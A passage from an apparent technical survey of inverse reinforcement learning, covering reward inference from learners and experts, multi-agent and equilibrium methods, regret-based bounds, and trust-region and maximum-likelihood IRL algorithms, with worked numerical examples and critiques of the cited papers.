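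The researchers also made a more informative comparison, correlating the estimate for an agent that keeps away with the true reward of one that follows, and vice versa. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.40, against 0.55 and 0.47 for the matching rewards. They attribute the positive values to the similar structure of the two rewards, which share the term for distance to the goal. But the two true rewards have a correlation of only 0.10 if every pair of positions counts equally, much lower than the correlations between the estimates and the wrong rewards.

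This is probably because the estimates mostly capture the goal. With the same equal weighting, the four correlations imply that the estimates correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 with closeness to the goal, but at most 0.17 with the preference about the other agent. Assuming only that each agent wants to reach the goal would give a correlation of 0.74 with either true reward. So the experiment is weak evidence that MA-LfL can recover what agents want from each other, the part a single-agent method would miss.

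Testing the predictions would avoid the problem with shaping, but the paper reports only correlations from its experiments. It also doesn't establish how well the method works with other learning rules, though Caliskan and colleagues expect it to work with PPO.

### Methods that assume equilibrium

Most work on inferring the rewards of several agents assumes that they have finished adapting to each other. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but this condition puts few limits on the rewards. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that any behaviour is an equilibrium if every payoff is zero. They narrow the search by assuming a payoff function with unknown parameters, and give algorithms that find suitable parameters in polynomial time.

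In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) illustrate the problem with two hunters who can each go after a stag or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, an observer learns that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone, but not what either would earn if the other hunted the hare. The inferred game may therefore have quite different equilibria from the real one.

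Entropy regularisation also helps when several agents learn at once. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent's policy is the softmax of its soft Q-values averaged over the other agents' actions, so another round of soft policy iteration would leave it unchanged. Freihaut and Ramponi show that only the reward averaged over the other agents' actions can be recovered from this equilibrium. Their upper bound on the data needed grows as 1/p⁴, where p is the probability of the rarest action, so halving p multiplies the bound by 16.

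When agents are learning, each change in their policies changes the average over other agents' actions, whereas more data from the same equilibrium only repeats one average. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, get this variation by observing the same agent in different groups, each of which has settled into its own equilibrium. The effective dynamics that the agent faces depend on its companions, so observing it in several groups can rule out rewards that fit one group but not another.

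Both papers treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique, but at low temperatures there can be several. The corridor has three at α = 0.1. In one, each person chooses a side at random, and in the other two they settle on opposite sides. The two learners reach none of these, because they keep switching sides together. An observer who pooled observations from many mornings would find each person on the window side about half the time, which matches the equilibrium for two people who don't care whether they collide.

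Learning the temperature is a separate problem. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers it together with the reward in two-player zero-sum games, but requires knowing the overall size of the Q-function's parameters.

*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) drops the equilibrium assumption and recovers payoffs for combinations of actions. It assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action, moves each score towards the payoff that action would have earned against the others' latest choices, and picks actions by a softmax over the scores. DIML searches for the payoff function that makes the observed sequence of actions most likely under this model. For a simplified version of the model, An and Du prove that the observer can learn how an agent's payoffs differ between its own actions, given what the others do, but not the part of its payoff that depends only on the others' actions.

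The main tests of DIML used games in which the state does not change. With four agents, five actions each and payoffs from a random neural network, DIML recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a method that fits a separate payoff to every combination of actions. When DIML assumed the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong temperature, it predicted the agents' behaviour under new learning parameters much less accurately.

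## Learners whose update rule is unknown

Soft inversion and LOGEL both work backwards through an update rule that the observer assumes the learner follows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the observer knows only that the learner ends up behaving well, in one of two senses. Under the weaker sense, no method can recover the sizes of the rewards.

### Two kinds of learner

The simplest setting has one state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action a and receives its reward R*(a), which is the same every time. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and before each round t gives an estimate Rₜ of the reward function.

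The regret of a learner is the total reward it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what it actually earned. A *no-regret* learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. With a regret of √T, for example, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The definition does not specify which update rule the learner uses.

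A *Boltzmann* learner picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is its current estimate of the rewards and β is an inverse temperature. Its estimates converge to the true rewards, in the sense that its largest error in each round, summed over T rounds, grows more slowly than T. But unless all the actions are equally good, the learner keeps taking worse actions at a steady rate because β is fixed, so its regret grows in proportion to T and it is not a no-regret learner.

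With several states, the optimal Q-function Q* takes the place of the reward. (Soft policy iteration doesn't quite fit this definition, because the values it converges to include entropy bonuses. In the two-state world it ends up moving out of A 59% of the time, compared with 62% for a softmax of Q*.)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the observer's estimates in three ways:

- Best-response distance is the true reward lost by taking the action that Rₜ rates highest.
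- KL distance is the KL divergence from the softmax policy for Rₜ to the softmax policy for R*.
- Reward error is the largest error in Rₜ for any action.

They sum each score over the rounds and ask whether the total can grow more slowly than T, which would make the average error approach zero.

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-response distance | can vanish | conjectured to vanish at a specific rate |
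| KL distance | cannot vanish in general | conjectured to vanish at a specific rate |
| Reward error | cannot vanish in general | can vanish, after normalisation |

### Copying the last action

The observer can find good actions by copying a no-regret learner. The estimate Rₜ assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's previous action and 0 to every other action, so an observer who maximises Rₜ repeats the learner's choices one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's, because the observer has to guess in the first round.

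An observer who only has to give one answer, at the end, can choose the action the learner took most often. With K actions and T rounds, the learner took this action at least T/K times, so its loss per round is at most K/T times the total regret. For two actions and a total regret of 32 after 1,000 rounds, the loss per round is at most 0.064.

With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound equal to the learner's regret plus the number of states. The argument works if one judges the observer's choices in the states the learner visits, but their definition runs the observer's own policies from the start, so a single early mistake can be impossible to undo. Suppose the first choice leads permanently to either a state worth 1 per step or a state worth 0, and the learner happens to choose the better one. The learner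 has no regret, but an observer who must commit before seeing that choice may lose 1 in every later step.

Copying also does nothing to help the observer beat the learner.

### Why the reward values are out of reach

Someone new to an office can buy lunch at either of two cafés. They try the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and from then on always go to the first because it is better. Their regret is never more than one day's difference between the cafés.

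Suppose the two lunches are worth either 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.4. The sequence of visits is the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimates. The two sets of values differ by 0.4 for each café, so every day's estimate is wrong by at least 0.2 in one case or the other. Over T days, the total error is at least 0.2T in one of the cases. Normalising the rewards doesn't help, because both pairs already add up to 1.

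Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result with an even simpler learner, which takes the same action in every round. With two actions, it has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or ½ and ½. The learner acts the same way in both cases, so the observer's reward error is at least ¼ per round in one of them. At β = 1, the KL distance is at least 0.029 per round.

The visitor to the cafés reveals no more than this learner, even though the visitor explores and this learner, perhaps unrealistically, never has to. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with noisy rewards, in which the learner chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to whichever action did best. A learner reveals the size of a difference only if the way it explores depends on that size.

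### Averaging a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner does this by never quite giving up on bad actions. The observer computes the fraction pₜ(a) of past rounds in which the learner took each action, and finds the rewards whose softmax gives those fractions:

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) [ ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all actions ] + σ/|A|.

Here |A| is the number of actions and σ is the sum of the true rewards. The observer has to know σ, because without it the rewards would be determined only up to a constant.

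Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 and β = 1, so the learner eventually takes the better action 73% of the time. If it chose at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, it would take the better action about 71% of the time overall, and the estimated rewards would be 0.94 and 0.06. The random rounds affect the estimates less as more data come in.

In general, the error in Rₜ is at most

(2/κβ) · √( 2 ln(2|A|(T−1)/ε) / (t−1) ) + (1/κ) · f(t−1)/(t−1)

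with probability 1 − ε, once every action has appeared. The function f bounds the total error in the learner's own estimates, and κ is the smallest probability that either pₜ or the final policy gives to any action. The first term comes from the randomness of the learner's choices and the second from its mistakes about the rewards.

κ can be tiny. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1, raising β from 1 to 10 raises the factor 2/(κβ) from about 7 to about 4,400. The settled learner would then take the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds, and until it appears the observer has no estimate at all.

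With one state, this is the same estimate that maximum-entropy IRL would give for an expert. The information comes from the learner's permanent randomness, and its early behaviour only adds error to the average. With several states, the method recovers Q* instead of the reward, and the observer must know the sum of the Q-values in every state. Fixing those sums amounts to choosing a shaping function, so the guarantee assumes that the ambiguity left by the soft inversion has already been resolved.

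The two conjectures are less open than the table suggests. With one state, if every estimated reward is within δ of the truth, the action that looks best costs at most 2δ and the KL divergence is at most 2βδ. Both averages therefore already go to zero. The open question is whether some method achieves a total KL distance of order β√(|A|T), without the penalty for rare actions. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small KL distance implies a small best-response distance. Their proposition turns a total of f(T) into a total of the same order, but the proof gives only √(T·f(T)).)

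### Knowing the type of algorithm

Guo and colleagues show how much the observer gains by knowing the learner's algorithm. One of their learners tries its remaining actions in turn and tracks the average reward of each. After n tries of each, it drops any action whose average is below the best by more than 2√(2 ln T / n). An observer who knows this rule can estimate how much worse a dropped action is by counting how many times the learner tried it. If T is 10,000 and the learner drops an action after 200 tries, the action is about 0.61 worse than the best one.

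The error of this estimate is of order √(ln n / n), where n is the expected number of tries. No method can do much better, whatever the learner's algorithm, because the error is at least 1/(16√n) for some set of rewards close to the true one. The worst actions are therefore the hardest to value, since a good learner soon stops trying them. If the observer doesn't know the constant in the rule, the method still recovers the differences up to a common scale.

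*Learning from a Bandit Learner* relaxes this requirement, so that the learner's algorithm need only belong to a certain family. One algorithm in the family chooses each action with probability Φ((μ − k)/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function, μ is the learner's current estimate of the action's reward, s is the uncertainty of that estimate, and k is a threshold, the same for all actions, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who knows the learner's prior and the noise in the rewards can calculate s from the number of times the action has been tried. Inverting Φ then gives the differences between the learner's estimates, because k cancels.

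Using the wrong member of the family can distort the inferred difference between actions. If two actions each have an uncertainty of 0.2 and the learner chooses the first with probability 80%, the inversion gives a believed difference of 0.34. But if the learner uses Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, the believed difference is only 0.24. The inversion also becomes unstable as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so it works only while the learner is still exploring.

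### Assuming that later behaviour is better

Another weak assumption is that the learner's later behaviour tends to be better than its earlier behaviour. T-REX, one of the methods in the LOGEL comparison, can use this. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, designed it for demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If J(τ) is the total estimated reward along trajectory τ, T-REX models the probability that τ₂ is better than τ₁ as

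exp J(τ₂) / ( exp J(τ₁) + exp J(τ₂) ),

and chooses the reward that makes the given rankings most likely. The reward depends only on the state, so the observer doesn't need to see actions.

In their main robot experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the trajectories by true reward. They then repeated the experiments with the trajectories ranked by the order in which a PPO learner produced them. The learner trained for 500 updates, and they recorded one 1,000-step trajectory after every fifth update. They trained T-REX on 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments, always labelling the segment from the later trajectory as better.

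On most of the data sets, agents trained on the resulting reward did about as well as agents trained on a reward learned from the true ranking. They also beat two imitation methods on every data set except one of the two for Ant. The first result fits a separate test on Hopper, where T-REX tolerated about 15% wrongly ordered pairs. However, the experiment still relied partly on the true reward, because Brown and colleagues used it to pick the trajectories, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for HalfCheetah, and added the known penalty for large actions to the learned reward.

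What ranking by time recovers is easiest to see with two policies. If the reward can take any value for each whole trajectory, then with unlimited data the best fit is

J(τ) = ln( P₂(τ) / P₁(τ) ) + constant,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of τ under the earlier and later policy. A trajectory scores well if it has become more common. For the driver's first improvement, this puts the ring road 0.62 ahead of the back streets with a right turn, which is the faster route. The assumption that later is better does hold here, since the average trip got shorter. Soft inversion ranked the routes correctly from this one change, but ranking by time needs the driver's third policy as well.

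### Assuming a bound on the losses

A bound on regret limits the possible rewards. If the learner's total regret is at most 30 and it took some action 100 times, that action can't be more than 0.3 worse than the best one. It could still be as good as the best one, as the impossibility result implies.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines bounds of this kind with the behaviour of an optimal expert. In its two-action example, the optimal expert takes the first action, so that action is at least as good as the second. A weaker agent takes the second action and is known to lose at most ξ, so the first action is better by at most ξ.

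Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the expert with K demonstrators. For each one, the observer knows an upper bound εₖ on how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. A learner's successive batches could serve as the demonstrators. A reward is feasible if it is consistent with all K bounds, and the observer can search the feasible rewards by linear programming. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but not enlarge it.

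They measure success by the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any feasible reward. Write d for the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, and d* for the optimal policy's shares. If the bounds are correct, the gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for any mixture of the demonstrators, where d and ε are the averages of their shares and bounds. Exact recovery follows if the mixture equals d* and its bound is zero.

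Suppose there is one state with two actions, and a demonstrator makes the right choice 95% of the time, with a bound of 0.05. The formula gives a gap of at most 0.15. A direct calculation lowers that limit to 0.053, because if a reward favoured the wrong action by more than that, this demonstrator's expected reward would be more than 0.05 below the optimum.

Kim and colleagues give another theorem for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but together cover the problem. The gap is at most δ if there is a suitable demonstrator for every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. That demonstrator must fall further short of the optimal policy under r̃ than under some correct reward, where its bound must be within δ of its actual loss.

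This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. If r̃ puts all the reward on an action that the optimal policy never takes, that policy earns nothing under r̃, so no demonstrator can do worse and the condition fails. With one state and two actions, it fails for every δ below 1, and 1 is the largest possible loss.

Exact recovery requires at least one bound of zero, which only an optimal demonstrator can truthfully have. For example, if there are two actions and every bound is at least 0.1, rewards of 0.45 for the right action and 0.55 for the wrong one are feasible whatever the demonstrators do, because no demonstrator can lose more than 0.1 under those rewards. Without an optimal demonstrator, the method can at best make the gap small, and even a small gap allows rewards that favour the wrong action.

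### Where maximum entropy and ranking go wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their gap is arbitrarily small while other methods keep a constant error. For maximum-entropy IRL, they add many bad demonstrators to one good one. Suppose three people who always take the wrong action join the demonstrator who is right 95% of the time. The right action now makes up 24% of the pooled choices, so a maximum-entropy fit with β = 1 for everyone gives all the reward to the wrong action. If the three newcomers have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, the feasible set does not change. Giving them a lower β would help the maximum-entropy fit, but enough of them would still outweigh the good demonstrator.

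The case against ranking is weaker. It rests on an example with three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second action, and one always takes the third. The ranking method is given only the comparisons that rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. Two of these three comparisons favour the second action, which ends up with all the reward. But the example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two who prefer the second action. Adding them moves all the reward to the best action. The example also includes an optimal demonstrator with a bound of zero, which makes exact recovery easy for the feasible-set method.

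The experiments are more encouraging than the coverage theorem. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only some of them. Kim and colleagues set every bound to 0.1 and chose the feasible reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy lost under the recovered reward.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
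| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The k-th knows k portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The k-th knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When the k-th demonstrator knows k portals, the twentieth is optimal, so the good result there is unsurprising. The result with 20 specialists is more interesting. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the coverage theorem, but the theorem's condition is so hard to meet that much of the result may come from the rule for choosing among feasible rewards. Testing the same rule without the bounds would help to separate the two explanations.

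A similar pattern appeared with a small language model and five demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for one with at most a single error 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

The main practical difficulty is finding the bounds, because measuring a demonstrator's loss requires the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but this requires another way to tell good behaviour from bad.

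## A finished expert: soft policy iteration inside the fitting loop

An expert's policy has stopped changing, so there is no improvement to invert. In the exact case, the expert's log-probabilities were a valid reward. But an observer with limited demonstrations can estimate those log-probabilities only poorly, and can't estimate them at all for states the expert never visited. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore fits the parameters θ of a reward r_θ so that its soft-optimal policy π_θ matches the demonstrations as closely as possible. The observer finds π_θ by running soft policy iteration on r_θ.

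### The gradient

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, measure the fit by the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions. At temperature 1 this is

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The soft-optimal policy satisfies ln π_θ(a|s) = Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s), where V_θ(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q_θ(s,a). Writing out the soft Q-value gives

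ln π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + γ E[ V_θ(s') ] − V_θ(s).

The last two terms are shaping. Along the expert's path they cancel except at the first state, which leaves

L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ].

So a reward fits well if the expert earns a lot under it compared with the most that any policy could earn, counting entropy.

To differentiate the second term, note that the derivative of V_θ(s) is the derivative of Q_θ(s,a) averaged over actions from π_θ. The derivative of Q_θ is ∇r_θ plus γ times the derivative of V_θ at the next state. Repeating this step by step gives the total of ∇r_θ along the path of π_θ, and so

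**∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E_{π_θ}[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ].**

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r_θ is the list of features. The gradient is then the expert's feature totals minus those of the soft-optimal policy for the current weights. It is zero when the totals match, the condition Ziebart and colleagues started from. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, maximising the likelihood is the dual of maximising entropy subject to matching features. The likelihood is also concave in the weights, so every local maximum is global.

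In the same two-state world, an expert starts in A and is soft-optimal for the true reward. The observer knows that only staying in B earns a reward, and has to find its weight, w. The expert's discounted number of stays in B is 0.519. At w = 0, the soft-optimal policy is uniform and the discounted number is 0.25. The gradient is the difference, 0.269, so the observer raises w.

### One soft improvement per reward step

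After each change in the reward, the observer needs the new soft-optimal policy before it can compute the next gradient. Finding that policy takes little compute in a small table, but it can take millions of steps for a simulated robot. Jacq and colleagues' observer trained for about 2 million steps on one fixed reward, so at that rate a fit with a thousand reward steps would need about 2 billion.

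Zeng and colleagues avoid this inner loop. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

1. Evaluate the current policy's soft Q-function under the current reward.
2. Make one soft policy improvement.
3. Sample one path from the expert's data and one from the new policy, and move θ along the difference between their totals of ∇r_θ.

The gradient in the third step is slightly wrong because the improved policy is not yet soft-optimal for the current reward. This hardly matters in the two-state world. The table gives the estimate of w, whose true value is 1, when the step size is 2 and the observer computes all the totals exactly.

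| Reward step | Forward problem solved each time | One soft improvement each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two updates can run together because the policy catches up faster than the reward moves away. Let eₖ be the largest gap, at round k, between the soft Q-values of the current policy and those of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

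eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + (2C/(1−γ)) ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖,

where C bounds the size of ∇r_θ. Each soft improvement shrinks the old gap by a factor of γ, and each reward step opens a new one. If every reward step has length d, the gap settles at no more than 2Cd/(1−γ)². With C = 1, that is 8d at γ = 0.5 but 20,000d at γ = 0.99, so an observer of a far-sighted expert may have to change the reward very slowly.

With a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the current and soft-optimal policies shrinks at the rate 1/√K, as does the average squared length of the gradient. For a neural-network reward, this guarantees only a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but for a linear reward it guarantees the best likelihood. Several linear rewards may share that likelihood if the features can express shaping.

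The proof assumes exact soft Q-values, which aren't available in the robot experiments, so Zeng and colleagues replaced the soft improvement step with ten episodes of soft actor-critic training. Given a single expert trajectory, their method scored 4,984 on Ant, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 4,572 for f-IRL, an earlier method that fits a state-only reward by matching the states the expert visits. On the other four tasks, its lead over f-IRL was smaller than the spread between runs. In practice, f-IRL also used a single loop, but it had no convergence guarantee, so the newer method's main advance is theoretical.

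They also tested the reward itself by training a new agent on it after disabling two of the ant's legs. The agent scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL's reward, 130 for AIRL's and 320 for the true reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) adapts the loop to an expert who maximises the long-run average reward, so the observer doesn't need to know a discount factor. Its method, inverse policy mirror descent, also penalises each new policy for moving away from the old one. With entropy regularisation, the new log-probabilities are a weighted average of the old ones and the current Q-values, up to a constant in each state. The method reaches a nearly stationary point in order 1/ε² steps, apart from an error from inaccurate Q-values that more steps don't remove. It scored higher than f-IRL on four of five robot tasks, including Humanoid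 (7,379 against 3,580), but lower on Ant (4,053 against 5,460).

All these methods still update a policy for every reward step, which *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) aims to avoid.

### A tool of the observer, not a model of the expert

The observer computes the soft improvements in this loop without assuming that the expert learned by soft policy iteration, or learned at all. A different method of finding the soft-optimal policy would give the same best-fitting reward. Learning from a Learner, however, assumes that the observed agent itself follows the update rule, and the recovered reward can be wrong if it doesn't.

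The intermediate policies in the loop contain no extra evidence about the expert, even though they look like a learner's. Between the second and third reward steps in the table, the observer's policy goes from staying in B 66% of the time to 75%. Applying Jacq and colleagues' inversion to that change gives a reward of 0.82 for staying in B, up to shaping, which is the observer's own estimate at the time rather than the expert's reward of 1.

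The loop assumes that the expert's final behaviour is at least close to soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen family. The data come only from that final policy, so they don't include the early mistakes that made a learner informative.

### How many simulator samples it takes

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, by Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, replaces the exact soft Q-values with estimates. The observer doesn't know the dynamics but has a generative model, a simulator that it can start from any state and action.

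In each round, the observer starts several simulated runs from every state-action pair and follows the current policy, continuing each run after each step with probability γ. A run reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so its undiscounted sum of rewards and entropy bonuses equals the discounted total on average. The observer uses these estimates for one soft policy improvement step. It then estimates the policy's feature totals in the same way, takes one gradient step on the reward weights, and scales the weights back if they leave a fixed bounded set. The final estimate is the average of the reward functions from all T rounds.

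Renard and colleagues analyse this as a game in which one player picks policies and the other picks rewards that make the expert look as good as possible. The policy player's average shortfall from the soft optimum and the reward player's average regret are both of order 1/√T, so under the averaged reward the expert is within order 1/√T of optimal in expectation. Cutting the demonstrations short adds error, and there is a further error if no reward in the family makes the expert optimal. Ignoring these two errors, the method needs order 1/ε² samples to find a reward under which the expert is ε-optimal.

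(The paper's count of samples omits the number of state-action pairs, although each pair needs its own runs. With 100 states and five actions, the actual number is about 250 times as large. The dependence on ε is unaffected.)

A guarantee about the policy takes more samples. The expert's shortfall under the recovered reward equals α/(1−γ) times the average KL divergence from the expert's policy to the soft-optimal one, taken over the states the expert visits. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of actions differ by at most √(KL/2), so the bound on the policy error scales with the square root of the shortfall. To halve this bound, the observer must cut the shortfall to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many samples. Recovering a policy within ε of the expert's in every state therefore takes order 1/ε⁴ samples, provided the expert visits every state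 often enough.

These figures count simulator samples, not demonstrations, and the bound lacks a term it needs for a small number of demonstrations. Suppose γ is close to 0 and an expert who chooses evenly between two actions gives one demonstration. The fitted reward is then higher for the observed action by 1, the most that the bounded set of weights allows. At α = 1, the expert falls 0.12 short of optimal under that reward, however many simulator samples the observer uses. The term is missing because the proof averages the demonstration error as if the fitted weights didn't depend on that error.

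The paper reports no experiments, and its guarantee holds only on average over runs. Re-estimating every state-action pair in every round would be impractical in a large environment.

### Why close policies can have distant rewards

An observer who matches the expert's policy closely may still infer the wrong reward. One reason is that a tiny error in the probability of a rare action can be a large error in its log-probability, and so in its inferred reward. The same problem arises with predictions of a learner's next policy.

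The second reason is that the expert's actions may have had little effect on what happened. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert receives a reward of 1 in state 1, and γ is 0.9. The next state is 0 with probability 0.25 regardless of the current state and action, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability slightly.

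If that amount is 0.05, the expert takes this action 49% of the time. An agent with the opposite reward, which loses 1 for being in state 1, takes it 51% of the time. These policies are so similar that an observer would need about 2,000 visits to state 0 to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

The mistake becomes expensive when the dynamics change. Suppose state 1 now becomes impossible to leave, and an agent in state 0 can choose whether to stay or go. An agent trained on the opposite reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time. Starting from either state with equal chance, it falls 4.81 short of the optimal total of 16.2 under the expert's reward. (The published formula for the new dynamics swaps the two states in one place, but the figure of 4.81 belongs to the version described here.)

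### Limiting the size of each step

Zeng and colleagues' guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so a single reward step can still make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* by limiting how much the reward changes. They estimate the likelihood of a new reward using the old policy in place of the new soft-optimal one. This overestimates the likelihood, because the old policy has a lower value under the new reward than the best policy does. Subtracting a large enough penalty for changing the reward turns the estimate into a lower bound, and raising the lower bound raises the true likelihood. But the theory requires the exact soft-optimal policy at every step, which brings back the computationally demanding inner problem.

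Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the change in the policy instead. Let ρ_E and ρᵢ be the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs under the expert and under the current policy πᵢ, which is soft-optimal for the current reward rᵢ. They first propose a large step in the reward,

r̃ = (1−ε) rᵢ + εβ ln( ρ_E / ρᵢ ),

which favours whatever the expert does more often than πᵢ. They then maximise r̃ plus entropy within a trust region, which means that the new policy's average KL divergence from πᵢ must stay below a limit. The result is generally not soft-optimal for r̃. Their main theorem identifies a reward for which it is.

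The limit acts like a penalty of η times the KL divergence, for some η ≥ 0. Since KL(π‖πᵢ) is minus the entropy of π minus the average of ln πᵢ, the new policy maximises

(1+η) · entropy + r̃ + η ln πᵢ.

Dividing by 1+η shows that it is soft-optimal for (r̃ + η ln πᵢ)/(1+η). And because πᵢ is soft-optimal for rᵢ, ln πᵢ is rᵢ plus shaping. Substituting this, the new policy is soft-optimal for

**rᵢ₊₁ = (1−ε') rᵢ + ε'β ln( ρ_E / ρᵢ ), with ε' = ε/(1+η).**

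The observer keeps the policy and shortens the reward step to match it. This again gives a reward and its exact soft-optimal policy without solving a full forward problem.

Diwan and colleagues describe the resulting improvement as monotonic. Their objective is the policy's entropy minus β times the KL divergence from its state-action frequencies to the expert's. Their proof shows that the reward step points in a direction that improves the dual of this objective, but this guarantees progress only if the step is short enough. Suppose there is one state, the expert takes the first of two actions 73% of the time, and the observer starts from a zero reward and a uniform policy. With β = 10, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, the next policy takes the first action 92% of the time, and the objective falls from −0.51 to −0.94. With η = 9, the next policy takes the first action 62% of the time, and the objective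 rises to 0.38. The trust region therefore has to be tight enough, and Diwan and colleagues list very loose trust regions among the cases where the method could fail.

In a grid world with exact calculations, the method recovered the expert's policy and, up to shaping, the expert's reward. For robots, a classifier trained to distinguish expert data from the policy's own estimates ln(ρ_E/ρᵢ). Diwan and colleagues tested two versions on eight tasks with 20 runs each. One uses a fixed schedule of penalties η, as the theory allows. The other enforces the limit separately in every state and uses the largest η it finds, which departs slightly from the theory. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, where 1 is the expert's score. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) uses a similar classifier directly as the reward.

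| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Trust region, limit in every state | 0.79 |
| Trust region, penalty only | 0.63 |
| GAIL | 0.33 |
| AIRL | 0.17 |

The version closest to the theory still scored almost twice as high as GAIL. Giving GAIL the same trust-region policy updates didn't close the gap, and neither did keeping the old classifiers without shortening the reward steps. These results are good evidence that the correction to the reward matters. On Ant, GAIL took 51 seconds per million steps, while the method took 71 to 82, depending on how many past classifiers it kept.

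A more direct test of the reward is to freeze it and train a new agent with it from scratch. Diwan and colleagues did this using a variant whose reward is linear in learned features.

| Task | Original training | New agent, same dynamics | New agent, changed dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 in wind, 0.30 in Mars gravity |
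| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |

If the policy from the original training were soft-optimal for the frozen reward, a new agent that found the optimum would do equally well. But new agents trained on AIRL's rewards under the same dynamics scored only 0.08 to 0.35. On Ant the score fell by almost a third. Either the approximations break the exact match between reward and policy, or PPO often fails to find the optimum from a new start. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

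## A finished expert: reward from recorded data without a simulator

The fitting loop usually needs a simulator, but often there is none, for example when the data are a survey of patients' decisions. The observer then has only recorded states, actions and next states. These are enough to recover a reward, because the expert's policy already contains most of the information needed.

### The log-policy as a reward

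For a finished expert with policy π, the inversion formula reduces to the reward α ln π(a|s). To check it against the soft Bellman equation, suppose that every state has a soft value of zero. The soft Q-value of an action is then just its reward, and the soft value of a state is

α ln Σₐ exp( α ln π(a|s) / α ) = α ln Σₐ π(a|s) = α ln 1 = 0,

as supposed. The soft-optimal policy is exp(Q(s,a)/α), which is π(a|s), so the expert is soft-optimal for this reward.

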